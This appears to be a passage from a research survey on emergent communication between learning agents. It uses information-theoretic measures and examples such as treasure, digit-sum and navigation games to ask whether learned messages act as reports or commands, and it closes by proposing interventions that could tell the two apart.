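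$$I(m;o_L)+I(m;a_L\mid o_L)=I(m;a_L,o_L)=I(m;a_L)+I(m;o_L\mid a_L)$$

The experimenter ignored the context when drawing the substitutes, so $I(m;o_L)=0$. Removing that term and rearranging gives the result. Conditional mutual information is never negative, so CIC is at least as large as IC.

To see what the right-hand side means, imagine an observer who knows what the listener did but not what it saw, and who then learns which message the listener received. If the message was "go left" and the listener simply obeyed, the observer learns nothing about the listener's view. If the message was "the treasure is beside the fountain" and the listener went left, the observer can infer that the fountain was on the left. The gap measures how much the observer can learn about the context from the message.

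Banerjee and Griffith (2015), in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*, already give this identity for any three variables, so it applies to IC and CIC when the variables are the message, context and action. They use terms from Williams and Beer (2010), who in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* divided the information that two sources carry about a target into three kinds. Unique information comes from only one source, redundant information is available from either, and synergistic information is available only from both together. With the message and context as sources and the action as target, IC is the message's unique information plus the redundant information, and CIC is the same unique information plus the synergistic information. The gap, CIC minus IC, is therefore synergy minus redundancy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*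 (2026) points out that summaries of this kind give only the net balance, not the amount of each.

The identity holds only if the substitute messages are independent of the context, and the usual calculations don't guarantee this. IC is normally computed from a log of real play, in which the speaker and listener may have had related observations. The one-step CIC algorithm of Lowe and colleagues uses the speaker's own message probabilities in each game, which can also vary with what the listener sees. If both scores are computed from the same dependent messages, the gap becomes $I(m;o_L\mid a_L)-I(m;o_L)$, which can be negative.

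### Marked reports and commands

The game that Chen proposed as an alternative to Zollman's is a good test because some of its messages are meant to be commands and others reports. Chen describes it abstractly, but we can picture it as another treasure game. The treasure is on the left or the right, and the listener can see a switch that is up or down. In half of the episodes the switch is disconnected, and the listener should go to the treasure's side. In the other half it is connected, and the passages cross over when it is down, so the listener should then go to the opposite side. The speaker can see where the treasure is and whether the switch is connected, but not the switch's position.

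Each message has two parts. In Chen's main example, one part is a marker, P if the switch is disconnected and Q if it is connected. The other part is A if the treasure is on the left and B if it is on the right. After PA, the listener goes left without needing to check the switch. After QA, the listener goes left if the switch is up and right if it is down. Chen interprets P as marking an imperative and Q as marking an indicative.

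| Messages compared | Observation information, bits | IC, bits | CIC, bits | Gap, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA and PB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| QA and QB | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

IC is zero for the Q messages because the switch is up half the time, so QA leads to "left" and "right" equally often. When the switch position is known, QA and QB always lead to different sides, so CIC is 1 bit. The gap between IC and CIC separates the two kinds of message exactly as Chen labels them, although observation information and CIC are each the same for both kinds.

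The gap can appear without a visible marker. This game has 24 perfect codes. In eight of them, each part of the message tracks one feature of the situation, and in the other 16, at least one part tracks no single feature. Simulated learners that found a perfect code reached one of the first eight about a third of the time. But all 24 codes have the scores in the table's last row, because each one uses a different message for each of the speaker's four possible observations.

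Chen concedes that someone could read every message in the game as indicative. P would then mean only "the switch is disconnected", and PA would mean that the switch is disconnected and the treasure is on the left. This objection is hard to dismiss because the speaker chooses between A and B by the same rule after either marker, and A always goes with treasure on the left. The gap rises from 0 to 1 bit because the listener has to take the switch into account, not because the speaker behaves differently. Chen suggests that the objection would be less attractive if the listener had to decide whether to consult its own observation before acting.

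### Adding two digits

The digit-summing game of Eccles and colleagues gives larger numbers. We can work out the scores for a perfect protocol, assuming that the two digits are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 9.

Suppose the speaker reports its digit and the listener adds the two digits. The totals are not equally likely, since 0 and 18 can each arise in one way and 9 can arise in ten, and the entropy of the answer is 4.03 bits. Once the message is known, ten answers remain equally likely, which leaves $\log_2 10=3.32$ bits of uncertainty. IC is the difference, 0.71 bits. With the listener's digit held fixed, each of the ten messages produces a different answer, so CIC is 3.32 bits.

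The gap is 2.61 bits, which is the average uncertainty about the listener's digit for an observer who knows only the answer. Learning the message removes all of that uncertainty. For example, if the answer is 12 and the message was "5", the listener's digit must have been 7.

In a variant of the game, the speaker sees both digits and announces their sum, which the listener repeats. The channel's 20 symbols are enough to name all 19 possible sums. If the experimenter draws substitute messages from the speaker's overall distribution of messages, IC and CIC are both 4.03 bits and the gap is zero.

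| Message | Messages used for scoring | IC, bits | CIC, bits | Gap, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's own digit | Independent substitutes | 0.71 | 3.32 | 2.61 |
| Sum of both digits | Independent substitutes | 4.03 | 4.03 | 0 |
| Sum of both digits | Those sent in real play | 4.03 | 3.32 | −0.71 |
| Last digit of the sum | Independent substitutes | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 |

Without independence, the gap can be negative, as in the third row. In real play, a listener that sees a 3 hears only totals from 3 to 12, so the announced total carries 0.71 bits about the listener's own digit, and the gap is -0.71 bits.

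However, independent substitutes include impossible totals, such as an announcement of "18" to a listener that sees a 3. The zero gap depends on the listener answering 18 anyway, but a trained network was never trained on that combination. If its response to impossible totals varied with its own digit, the experimenter would measure a gap even though the listener repeated every total it heard in real play.

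In the last row, the speaker sees both digits but sends only the last digit of the total. A listener that sees a 7 and hears "2" can work out that the answer is 12, because a total of 2 is impossible. It has to use its own digit, yet the gap is zero, because the message determines the last digit of the answer in every context and the context determines only whether to put a 1 in front. A zero gap can therefore occur even when the listener uses its context, if the message determines one feature of the action and the context affects another.

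### Reports without a gap

A report also produces no gap if the listener has nothing relevant to combine it with. In the two-place treasure game, if the speaker only reports where the treasure is and the listener can't see it, IC and CIC are both 1 bit.

The choice of test episodes can have the same effect. If the listener in the digit game sees a 3 in every episode, the speaker's reports have an IC and a CIC of 3.32 bits each, and the gap disappears even though neither agent has changed its policy. Researchers would need to know which contexts matter and test across them.

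Contexts that matter may also be rare. In the rockfall example, suppose the speaker reports the treasure's side and the listener can see whether the right-hand passage is closed. The listener then goes right only if it hears B and the passage is open. With rockfalls in half the episodes, IC is 0.311 bits, CIC is 0.5 bits and the gap is 0.189 bits. With rockfalls in one episode in 100, the gap shrinks to 0.03 bits, although the listener follows the same rule.

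An estimate from sampled actions could easily produce a gap of that size by chance. Estimates from counts are biased upward, and the bias is worse when the experimenter has to divide the data by context. If a listener ignores its messages and there are two symbols, two actions and 50 contexts, each context occurs about 20 times in 1,000 episodes. CIC would be too high by about 0.036 bits and IC by less than 0.001, so a gap would appear even though the messages have no effect. Calculating both scores from the listener's action probabilities avoids this problem.

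### Commands with a gap

In the rockfall example, B could also mean "go right", said to a listener that obeys unless the passage is closed. The policies and scores are the same under either reading. A positive gap can therefore come from a command that the listener obeys only in some contexts.

Its size then depends on what the listener does when it disobeys. Suppose that A means "go left" and B means "go right". The listener is free in half of the episodes, when it obeys, and busy in the other half:

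| What the listener does when busy | IC, bits | CIC, bits | Gap, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays where it is | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Goes left | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.189 |
| Tosses a coin between left and right | 0.189 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| Does the opposite of what it is told | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first three rows, the listener obeys equally often and the messages have the same causal influence on it. The gap differs because, in the pooled counts, a busy listener that goes left appears to obey "go left", while one that stays put doesn't appear to obey either command. The contrary listener in the last row has the same scores as a listener responding to Chen's Q messages.

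The second row also shows that the gap can be smaller than the interaction between message and context. The row has the same structure as logical AND, for which Banerjee and Griffith report some consensus on 0.5 bits of synergy and 0.311 bits of redundancy. The redundancy arises because either an A or a busy listener is enough to rule out "right". On this account, all of the message's influence depends on the context, but the gap is only 0.189 bits, the synergy minus the redundancy.

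*Mastering emergent language* reports a case of partial obedience. When the researchers took over the guide's channel, the learner performed a pirouette and a waltz on command in a simple level. But when they sent random messages, it did not always take the expected action. They concluded that the learner did not follow guidance blindly and that what it saw always remained important. The identity requires random messages because they break the link between the guidance and the learner's view. A gap measured this way might be positive even if the guide had only ever given instructions.

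### Motor actions and destinations

The scores also depend on how the researcher describes the listener's actions. Suppose there is a blue door and a red door, one on each side, and only the listener can see which is which. The speaker says "go to the blue door" or "go to the red door", and the listener obeys. In half of the episodes the blue door is on the left:

| Description of the action | IC, bits | CIC, bits | Gap, bits |
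|---|---|---|---|
| Turned left or turned right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reached the blue door or reached the red door | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The message is a command, but it looks like a report if the log records movements. The listener has to combine the command with its view of the doors to decide which way to turn, much as it would if the speaker said the treasure was behind the blue door.

The same method works on a report. In the digit game, we could record, instead of the listener's answer, how much it added to its own digit. If the message was "5", the listener added 5, whatever digit it saw. IC then rises from 0.71 to 3.32 bits and the gap falls to zero.

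CIC doesn't change in either example, because it compares messages within one context, where the new names correspond one-to-one to the old ones. IC does change, because it pools contexts, so the researcher has to decide which actions in different contexts count as the same, and there is often no neutral way to do this. Motor actions are convenient because a reinforcement learning agent's policy outputs them directly, but almost any command that names a place or an object will then show a gap. Classifying actions by destination fits such commands better, but then a report that reliably leads the listener to the place it mentions will show no gap.

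### Where the speaker drops out

If the experimenter drew the substitute messages independently of the context, a positive gap shows that the listener's action, as described, depends on both the message and the context. If the action depended only on the message and chance, the context would be unrelated to both message and action, and $I(m;o_L\mid a_L)$ would be zero. If it depended only on the context and chance, the message would be unrelated to both context and action, and the term would again be zero. A positive gap is therefore useful evidence for a researcher who wants to know whether a listener does more than map each symbol to a fixed action, and neither IC nor CIC alone provides it.

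Researchers have applied related decompositions to language models, but to different variables. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) measures how much two agents' current states jointly predict their future states beyond what each predicts separately. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses a language model's probabilities to divide the influence of several speakers on one target's language into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Neither paper measures the gap described here, which would require including the listener's private context as one of the sources.

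The gap doesn't show why the speaker sent a message. It depends only on the listener's policy, the distribution of contexts and the frequencies of the substitute messages. The experimenter draws the substitutes at random, which removes the connection between each message and what the speaker saw or wanted. Two speakers with the same symbol frequencies will produce the same gap with the same listener, even if one tells the truth and the other always lies.

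A speaker can even steer a listener that treats its messages as reports. Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, separated influence that is the same in every state of the target from influence that depends on the target's state. They connected this to the distinction in control theory between open-loop control, where a controller acts without observing the target's state, and closed-loop control, where it observes the state first. In one of their examples, a target keeps its state after one signal and switches after the other. If a controller can observe the target's current state, it has complete control over the next one. Otherwise, it can't choose where the target ends up. All of the signal's influence in this example depends on the target's state, and the gap would be 1 bit.

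The speaker in the digit game can control the listener in the same way. Suppose the speaker can see that the listener holds a 7 and aims for an answer of 12, whatever the true sum is. It sends "5". The listener treats this as a report of the speaker's digit, adds 7 and answers 12. This is a steering message under the definitions used for learned messages, because the speaker chose it for the action it would produce. If the speaker still uses all ten digits equally often overall, the gap is 2.61 bits, the same as for honest reports.

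## Learned messages that both describe and direct

Researchers who study trained agents usually publish one set of results linking messages to what the speaker saw and another linking them to what the listener did. Comparing the two can show whether a particular message can be read as a report, a command or both.

### Treasure Hunt, symbol by symbol

In Treasure Hunt, the finder can locate the treasure but only the collector can reach it. When Eccles and colleagues trained agents on the game reward alone, 28 percent of runs exceeded a final reward of 13, the best result without communication. The share rose to 64 percent with the listening loss, 84 percent with the signaling loss and 94 percent with both. Agents still often learned a limited code in which the finder reported on only one tunnel.

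Eccles and colleagues analyzed two runs trained with both losses, the one with the median final reward and the one with the highest. They recorded 100 episodes of each. These are the percentages for the median run, where tunnel 4 is the rightmost:

| Finder's symbol | Treasure in 1 | In 2 | In 3 | In 4 | Collector moves up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 35 | 46 | 14 | 46 | 34 | 5 |
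| 1 | 36 | 35 | 22 | 7 | 20 | 5 | 49 | 26 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 75 | 48 | 32 | 17 | 3 |
| 3 | 32 | 35 | 24 | 9 | 78 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 27 | 28 | 24 | 20 | 14 | 3 | 73 | 9 |

In this run, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and signaled for the rest of the episode whether the treasure was there. Symbol 2 usually meant that it was. This symbol shifted the probabilities by 0.83 bits from a baseline of four equally likely tunnels.

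The collector mostly moves up or right when it hears symbol 2. These moves make sense if the symbol is a report, because a collector in the wrong tunnel has to climb out before it can walk to the correct one. They fit equally well with a command that names a destination, such as "go to the last tunnel". They don't fit very well with a command that names a single step, such as "move right", because the collector moves up more often than right.

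The other symbols are harder to interpret as reports of where the treasure is. Symbols 1 and 3 occur with almost the same treasure locations, yet the collector mostly moves down with symbol 1 and up with symbol 3. Symbol 4 carries almost no information about the treasure's location (about 0.01 bits), but the collector moves down 73 percent of the time. The best run has a pair like symbols 1 and 3. The treasure is in the last tunnel 48 percent of the time with symbol 0 and 44 percent with symbol 2, but the collector's most common move is up with symbol 0 and down with symbol 2.

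Eccles and colleagues say that the collector moves more in the direction the symbols indicate. This is true of left and right but doesn't explain up and down.

The table pools all time steps, as IC does, so a common cause could produce the same pattern even if symbol 3 does not mean "climb" and symbol 4 does not mean "go down". For example, the finder can see the bottom of a tunnel from below, so it can see the collector arrive and take the treasure. The collector then has to climb out, whatever symbol it receives. If the finder tended to send symbol 3 at that moment, the symbol would coincide with upward moves even if the collector ignored it. The finder also receives the collector's symbols, which might reveal something about where the collector is. Symbol 3 could therefore report an event rather than the treasure's location, direct the collector to climb, or have no effect.

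Sending one symbol continuously, with no other intervention, brought the collector to the tunnel it indicated much sooner in the median run. In the best run, the average time fell from 85.4 to 41.3 steps. Eccles and colleagues measured the time to reach a point three squares from the bottom, where the collector was just too far away to see the treasure, so seeing it can't explain the faster arrival. But the collector would arrive just as quickly whether it treated the symbol as a report of treasure or as an order to go there.

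### A guide that sees what the learner sees

*Mastering emergent language* used BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which an agent receives a written mission such as "put the green box next to the green ball". The researchers first trained an expert by reinforcement learning, then trained a Guide to imitate the expert's actions. Information from the Guide's memory could reach the part of its network that chose actions only through a message of two tokens, each with three options, so there were only nine possible messages. The researchers then sent these messages to a new Learner, which also learned by imitating the expert, and continued to adjust the Guide as the Learner trained.

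The Guide and the Learner receive the same mission and the same view of the grid, so the Guide has no private observation to report. The Learner could eventually solve every level alone, but the messages helped it learn faster.

In the simplest level, the Guide clearly preferred a particular message when the target was straight ahead, on the left or on the right. Its choice varied more when the target was out of sight. The messages were also associated with particular actions. In a harder level, the best Guide took the same action every time it sent a certain message.

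If the target is on the left, the Guide should turn left, so these correlations fit both "the target is on the left" and "turn left". The training method suggests that the messages are commands. The Guide's action module received only the message, and training rewarded the Guide only for predicting the expert's next action, so it gained nothing by encoding details of the scene that didn't affect that action. But this argument is based on the network's design, and a Guide trained to describe the target's direction could have produced the same correlations.

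When the researchers took over the channel, they chose messages by the actions that usually went with them. To get the Learner to spin on the spot, they sent the same message four times. For a larger circle, they repeated a pattern of three messages four times. They also sent random messages and measured "obedience", the share that produced the expected action.

The test doesn't rule out that the messages are reports, although the name suggests commands. If the researchers had looked for the message that meant "the target is on the left", they would probably have chosen the same one as for "turn left". A Learner that believed this report four times in a row would also have turned in a full circle. CIC fell on most levels as the Learner improved, but this doesn't help to distinguish commands from reports, because an experienced Learner has less need of either.

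Guides also helped Learners on levels that the Guides had never encountered. Sumers and colleagues found in their simulations that descriptions can be more useful than instructions in new situations, but either could explain this result, because the Guide sends a new message at every step, and "turn left" works as well on an unfamiliar level as "the target is on the left".

### An oracle with a map

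*Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (Patel, Wani and colleagues, 2021) studied navigation in realistic 3D buildings. One agent, the oracle, can't move but has a map showing the goals and the navigator's position and heading. The navigator sees only what is in front of it and knows the color of the next goal. It can step forward, turn by 30 degrees or declare that it has found the goal. The agents exchange two rounds of messages before every move.

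Patel and colleagues tested two kinds of channel. One carried two unrestricted numbers, and the other carried probabilities for two words. These are the results when the navigator had to find three goals in order:

| Agents | Goals found, percent | Weighted by path efficiency, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator alone | 26 | 16 |
| Random numbers as messages | 28 | 18 |
| Random word probabilities as messages | 24 | 16 |
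| Learned messages of two numbers | 63 | 39 |
| Learned messages of two word probabilities | 70 | 50 |
| One agent with the map | 70 | 52 |

Random messages gave almost no benefit, so the larger network and extra input can't account for the gain.

On the number channel, a simple classifier identified which of eight colors the goal was from the navigator's first message 69.7 percent of the time. If the goal was red, we could translate this message as "my goal is red" or "tell me where the red goal is". Another classifier used the oracle's later message to predict which of four ranges contained the angle between the navigator's heading and the goal. It was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

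On the word channel, Patel and colleagues sorted the oracle's messages into three groups according to the probability of the first word. A classifier that knew the goal's position relative to the navigator could predict the group with about 89 percent accuracy. They also recorded what the navigator did after each kind of message, in percent:

| Where the goal usually is | Forward | Turn left | Turn right | Declare found |
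|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind or out of view | 43.9 | 24.7 | 30.6 | 0.8 |
| Close, in front | 52.2 | 28.7 | 18.8 | 0.3 |
| Farther away, in front | 63.4 | 18.9 | 17.7 | 0.0 |

The differences between the rows are small. If the three groups were equally common, IC would be only 0.03 bits, even though the channel nearly triples the number of goals found. Walls may partly explain this, since the same message can require different moves in different places. Sorting the probabilities into three groups also discards detail.

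Patel and colleagues treat this table as evidence of positive listening. The correlation between messages and moves is weak evidence on its own, because the goal's position could affect both. The gain over random messages is much stronger evidence. The table also doesn't show whether the messages describe or direct. After the third kind of message, the navigator mostly moves forward and never declares the goal found, which fits both "the goal is some way ahead" and "keep going".

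They also replaced the oracle's messages with random ones whenever the navigator could see the goal, which made no difference to overall performance. When they put an incorrect goal in the scene without changing the oracle's map, the share of goals found fell to 29 percent. They concluded that the navigator ignores the oracle when a goal is visible.

This result is consistent with the messages being either reports or commands. A listener no longer needs a report about something it can see, but an agent trained on reward would also learn to disregard commands when it could do equally well without them. It's odd that the oracle used most of its symbols to distinguish goals within the navigator's field of view, but walls may have hidden many of these goals, in which case the messages would still have been useful.

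The paper's conclusion lists both a command, "look behind", and a report, "goal is close in front", as examples of "egocentric instructions". *Learning to cooperate*, another navigation study, also interprets some signals as directions, such as "left" and "up", and others as places, such as "upper left room". Naming a place sounds more like a report, but it could also tell the receiver where to go.

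### A fruit and two tools

Bouchacourt and Baroni separated the question of what messages refer to from the question of how they affect the partner. They called the first semantic and the second pragmatic. In their game, one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools, and which tool is better depends on the properties of all three objects.

When the agents had no memory, the one that saw the fruit affected the one that saw the tools more than the other way around, with Message Effect scores of 5.0 and 3.9. This makes sense because the agent that saw the tools made the final choice in 85 percent of games. In 88 percent of games, each agent sent at least one message that noticeably affected the other, compared with 1.4 percent when the researchers blocked the channel.

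To find out what the messages referred to, Bouchacourt and Baroni trained classifiers on conversations from successful games. These are the percentages of objects the classifiers identified correctly:

| Messages used | Fruit | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the agent that saw the fruit | 37 | 23 | 17 |
| From the agent that saw the tools | 14 | 32 | 25 |
| From both agents | 37 | 31 | 24 |
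| None, guessing from frequencies | 6 | 9 | 8 |

Messages were mostly about what their sender had seen. This is better evidence that agents report their observations than the decoding results from the navigation games are, because an agent that sees only the fruit can't know which of the two tools to recommend.

The evidence isn't conclusive, however. The fruit-seeing agent's messages also carried some information about the tools, perhaps because its partner had already described them. An agent that knows about the tools can recommend one. Bouchacourt and Baroni suggest that correlations between fruits and tools might explain this result instead. Using only successful games could create such correlations, since some combinations are easier to get right.

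A message based only on the fruit can also be translated as a general command, such as "choose something that cuts" instead of "the fruit is hard". There were ten symbols for the 21 kinds of fruit used in training, so not every fruit could have its own symbol. Fruits that need similar tools also have similar properties, so if the agents gave those fruits the same symbol, the code would look like both a set of commands and a set of descriptions.

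### Newer attempts to decode messages

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) automates part of the decoding. Its algorithm groups messages by a property of the picture the speaker saw, such as a shape. It then finds message positions where the symbol is always the same within a group, and discards positions that never change in any group.

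They tested it on a referential game with pictures of two shapes. In one code, seven of the ten positions never changed. The other three carried information about the shapes and whether they were filled, but not about how they were arranged. Listeners using this code chose the right picture only 23.5 percent of the time. With photographs, listeners were right about 95 percent of the time, but the messages shared almost no structure with the pictures' listed attributes.

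Vanderplaetse and colleagues didn't replace any messages, so they didn't test which parts of a message the listener used. Even that test wouldn't show whether the messages were reports or commands, because in this game "the target has two filled circles" and "choose the picture with two filled circles" lead to the same choice.

Other recent studies do intervene, but *Auditability Is Not One Property* makes no claim about what its symbols mean. The signaling test in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* covers only whether the sender's answer is correct, but the receiver may respond to something else in the message, such as the answer itself or the reasoning behind it. Finding both signaling and listening therefore doesn't show that the receiver uses the information the signaling test detected.

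Martinez and colleagues removed their influence objective and concluded that describing the environment faithfully wasn't enough. The full system's messages need not have been commands, though, because a well-chosen report can also influence a listener helpfully.

### When the observation determines the action

In many of these games, the speaker's observation largely determines what the listener should do. Let $a^*$ be the listener's best action. If each observation has its own best action, and no two observations share one, then knowing either tells us the other, so

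$$I(m;o_S)=I(m;a^*)$$

A classifier that can recover the observation from the message can therefore recover the best action equally well. Improving the classifier strengthens the evidence that the message is a report and the evidence that it is a command by the same amount. Replacing the message doesn't distinguish the two either, as in the two-place treasure game.

*Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) uses the link between observations and actions to infer what messages mean. In its grid game, the speaker sees only the goal, while the listener sees its own location and the message. An outside observer sees the message and the listener's moves, and infers which goals are possible by assuming both agents are rational. For example, if the listener moves right twice and then up after hearing "0011", the goal must be in one of the two rightmost columns. The moves support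 interpreting the message as a description of where the goal is, and equally as an instruction on where to go.

The link is weaker when the speaker can't work out the best action alone. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues built a game in which two agents must together pick up whichever of two items has the higher score, but each agent sees only one score. Scores in training range from 5 to 250, so an agent that sees a score of 22 can be fairly sure that the other item is better, and "this score is low" and "go to the other item" mean nearly the same thing. If both scores are high, neither agent can choose reliably until it learns something about the score the other agent sees.

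In tests where both scores were high, agents that could exchange messages succeeded 85 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for agents trained without messages or sight of each other. Classifiers also predicted the items' scores and positions from the messages better than chance. This suggests the agents used reports, at least until one knew enough to give a command. But comparing agents with and without a channel doesn't show which messages had which effects.

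Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, went further in separating the speaker's observation from the listener's best action. They wanted to know whether agents would develop messages about themselves. Each agent has a private number $s$ from 0 to 2 and a separate context number $c$, which is from 0 to 5 during training. The listener's correct response to its partner at step $t$ is

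$$a^*=(s_S+c_L+t)\bmod 3$$

where $s_S$ is the speaker's private number and $c_L$ is the listener's context. The speaker doesn't see $c_L$. Whatever the speaker's number is, each of the three possible actions is correct equally often, so the number alone doesn't tell the speaker which action to recommend.

Suppose the speaker reports its number perfectly and the listener always responds correctly. Observation information is then $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits, and CIC is also 1.58 bits if the substitute messages name the three numbers equally often. IC is zero because each message leads to all three actions equally often, so the message alone gives no information about the best action.

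Wu and Xiao found that the trained agents' messages mainly carried information about the sender's own number. An agent could still give commands if its partner had first revealed its own context. But by one of their criteria, a self-referring message should carry almost no information about the sender's context once the sender's number is known. If the agents meet this criterion, they aren't revealing their contexts, so an agent can't tell which action would be correct for its partner.

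Of the studies described here, this one makes the strongest case that the messages are reports. That case depends on what the speaker could know, because the scores would be the same whether the message meant "my number is 1" or "add 1 to your own total". The second reading is a command, but it gives the listener an operation to apply to its own context rather than a particular action to take.

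## Interventions that could separate reports from commands

Wu and Xiao's case for reports depended on a game in which the speaker couldn't work out the listener's best action. In most games the speaker can, so an experimenter has to vary the speaker's observation and the listener's best action independently. Lowe and colleagues called for new metrics for messages that share an observation or get another agent to act. As a start, they suggested changing something in the environment to see whether the messages change, then changing the messages to see whether the environment does. For this method they cited *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), which analyzes when an agent has an incentive to control a variable.

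At least four proposed tests could build on that suggestion. None is an established metric, though researchers have tried parts of them. An invented game helps show what each test would detect and where it would fail.

### A ring-shaped corridor

Remove the center cell from a three-by-three grid, so that the other eight cells form a ring. The listener starts in the middle of the bottom row, turns left or right and keeps walking. The treasure is in the middle of the left side, the top or the right side, which we can call west, north and east. A rockfall blocks one of the two top corners. Both agents see the rockfall, but only the speaker sees the treasure. It sends one symbol before the listener turns, and both agents earn 1 if the listener reaches the treasure. Each of the six situations is equally likely and has one correct turn:

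| | Treasure west | Treasure north | Treasure east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockfall at top left | Left | Right | Right |
| Rockfall at top right | Left | Left | Right |

A reporting speaker could send W, N or E for the treasure's place, and the listener would combine this with its view of the rockfall. A steering speaker could send L or R for the correct turn, and the listener would obey. Both pairs always succeed, while a listener without messages succeeds at most two-thirds of the time. (With equally common substitute messages, IC and CIC differ by 0.25 bits for the reports and not at all for the commands, but that gap depends only on the listener.)

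These are the outcomes we would expect from the four tests:

| Test | Reporting speaker | Steering speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Move the treasure from west to north, with the rockfall at top right | W changes to N | L stays L |
| Move the rockfall from top right to top left, with the treasure in the north | N stays N | L changes to R |
| Train a new listener to name the treasure's place | Right 100% of the time | Right 67% of the time |
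| Reverse the listener's turns and let the speaker keep learning | Code stays the same, if the speaker follows a fixed rule | Speaker swaps L and R |
| Compare messages that lead to the same turn, with the rockfall at top right | W and N produce different beliefs | Only L leads to a left turn |
| Predict the treasure's place from the listener's network | Up to 100% right | At most 67% right |

### Moving the treasure and the rockfall

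The simplest test first changes the fact that the message might report (here, the treasure's place) while the best action stays the same. It then changes the best action while that fact stays the same, by changing something else the speaker can see (here, the rockfall). The speaker has to see this second change. If its whole observation stayed the same, a trained speaker that has stopped learning would send each message with the same probability as before, even though the best action had changed.

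*Learning to cooperate* placed the goal in every open cell of a five-by-five grid and recorded the sender's message each time. With nine symbols, most symbols covered goals along one shortest path, which looks like route instructions. But some symbols stood for a single cell, and senders tended toward one symbol per cell as the number of symbols grew. The number of available symbols could therefore determine whether messages look like routes or places. Moving a wall wouldn't have helped tell the two apart, because the sender saw only the goal. The best route would have changed but the message wouldn't, so even a sender that gave routes would have seemed to be reporting the goal's location.

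In *Over-communicate no more*, the speaker sees the whole maze, but its view rotates to match the direction the listener is facing. Turning the listener around therefore changes both the speaker's observation and the best move.

The ring has perfect codes that the test can't classify. The rockfall always leaves one possible treasure site on one side and two on the other. In one such code, the speaker sends A if the treasure is in the site alone on its side and B otherwise. The listener sees the rockfall, so it can always work out the correct turn, but the message stays B under both changes in the table. Another such code gives the locations of both the treasure and the rockfall, so its message would change both times.

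Training may favor such compact codes. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) found that the entropy of trained speakers' messages tended to approach the minimum that the task required. When the listener already knew some binary digits of the number being transmitted, the speaker sent roughly as much information as the listener lacked. In the ring, reports of the treasure's place have an entropy of 1.58 bits, commands have 1 bit, and the code based on which site stands alone has 0.92 bits, which is the minimum. A speaker under this pressure might drop details about the treasure even if it has no tendency to give commands.

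The pressure may be weaker than that result suggests. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.57 between entropy and task success, but does not call this strict minimization and states that more work is needed to settle the question.

A clean result establishes which fact the message follows, but it doesn't fully settle whether the message is a report or a command. If the message follows the turn, we can still translate L as the report "the clear route to the treasure starts on the left", which is a fact about the ring.

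### Giving the listener a new task

A report should remain useful when the listener has to do something else with the same information. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when this makes descriptions better than instructions. Their model is a contextual bandit, a task in which an agent picks one of the options in front of it and its choice doesn't affect which options come next. The options are mushrooms. There are nine kinds, combining three colors with three textures:

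| Feature | Effect on a mushroom's value |
|---|---|
| Green, red, blue | +2, 0, −2 |
| Spotted, solid, striped | +1, 0, −1 |

Each patch contains three of the nine kinds, which gives 84 possible starting patches. The speaker knows the values and sees the first patch. It makes one statement, and the listener then picks a mushroom from each of $H$ patches. An instruction names a mushroom, and the listener takes it if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature. The speaker chooses whichever statement earns the listener the most on average:

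$$U=\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}+\left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}$$

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues simulated horizons $H$ from 1 to 10 for all 84 patches. Instructions did better at short horizons and descriptions did better at longer ones. When the listener picks only once, a speaker can name the best mushroom in the patch, for the highest possible average score of 1.75.

A particular mushroom appears in only a third of later patches. A listener that follows an instruction to take a mushroom worth $v$ averages $v/4$ per later patch, or 0.75 for the best kind. If the speaker always names the best mushroom in the first patch, the listener averages 0.57 per patch over ten patches. A listener that knows only that green is worth 2, and takes a green mushroom whenever it can, averages about 1.29.

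People showed the same preference. In an experiment with 99 participants advising imaginary tourists, most chose instructions for tourists visiting only one patch and descriptions for tourists who would later visit others.

But the model doesn't show that a message that transfers well is a report in the sense used for learned messages. Its speaker chooses descriptions, like instructions, for their effect on what the listener does. It will even exaggerate, telling the listener that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1, if this leads to better choices. That is a steering message in the form of a description. (The participants mostly stuck to true descriptions.)

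A listener can also extract general information from an instruction by inferring why the speaker gave it. When Sumers and colleagues added this reasoning to their listener, the listener earned 0.42 more per future patch after people's instructions, but slightly less after their descriptions. Good performance on a new task may therefore come from the listener's inferences rather than from descriptions given by the speaker.

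For learned codes, *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) describes a suitable procedure. Researchers stop training the speaker, which prevents it from developing a new code for a new task. They then use it to turn each image into a message and train new listeners to do different tasks with those messages. In *Mastering emergent language*, Guides helped Learners on unfamiliar levels, but the Guides also kept learning, so the result doesn't isolate what their original messages contained.

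In the ring, the new task could be to name the treasure's place. A new listener would always be right with W, N and E, but only two-thirds of the time with L and R, since each command leaves two places possible in some situations. With no message, it would be right a third of the time. This version of the test has a serious weakness because a newly trained listener is a decoder, so it measures how much information the messages carry about the treasure, which observation information already measures. A steering speaker would get a perfect score if it chose among synonyms for each turn according to the treasure's place.

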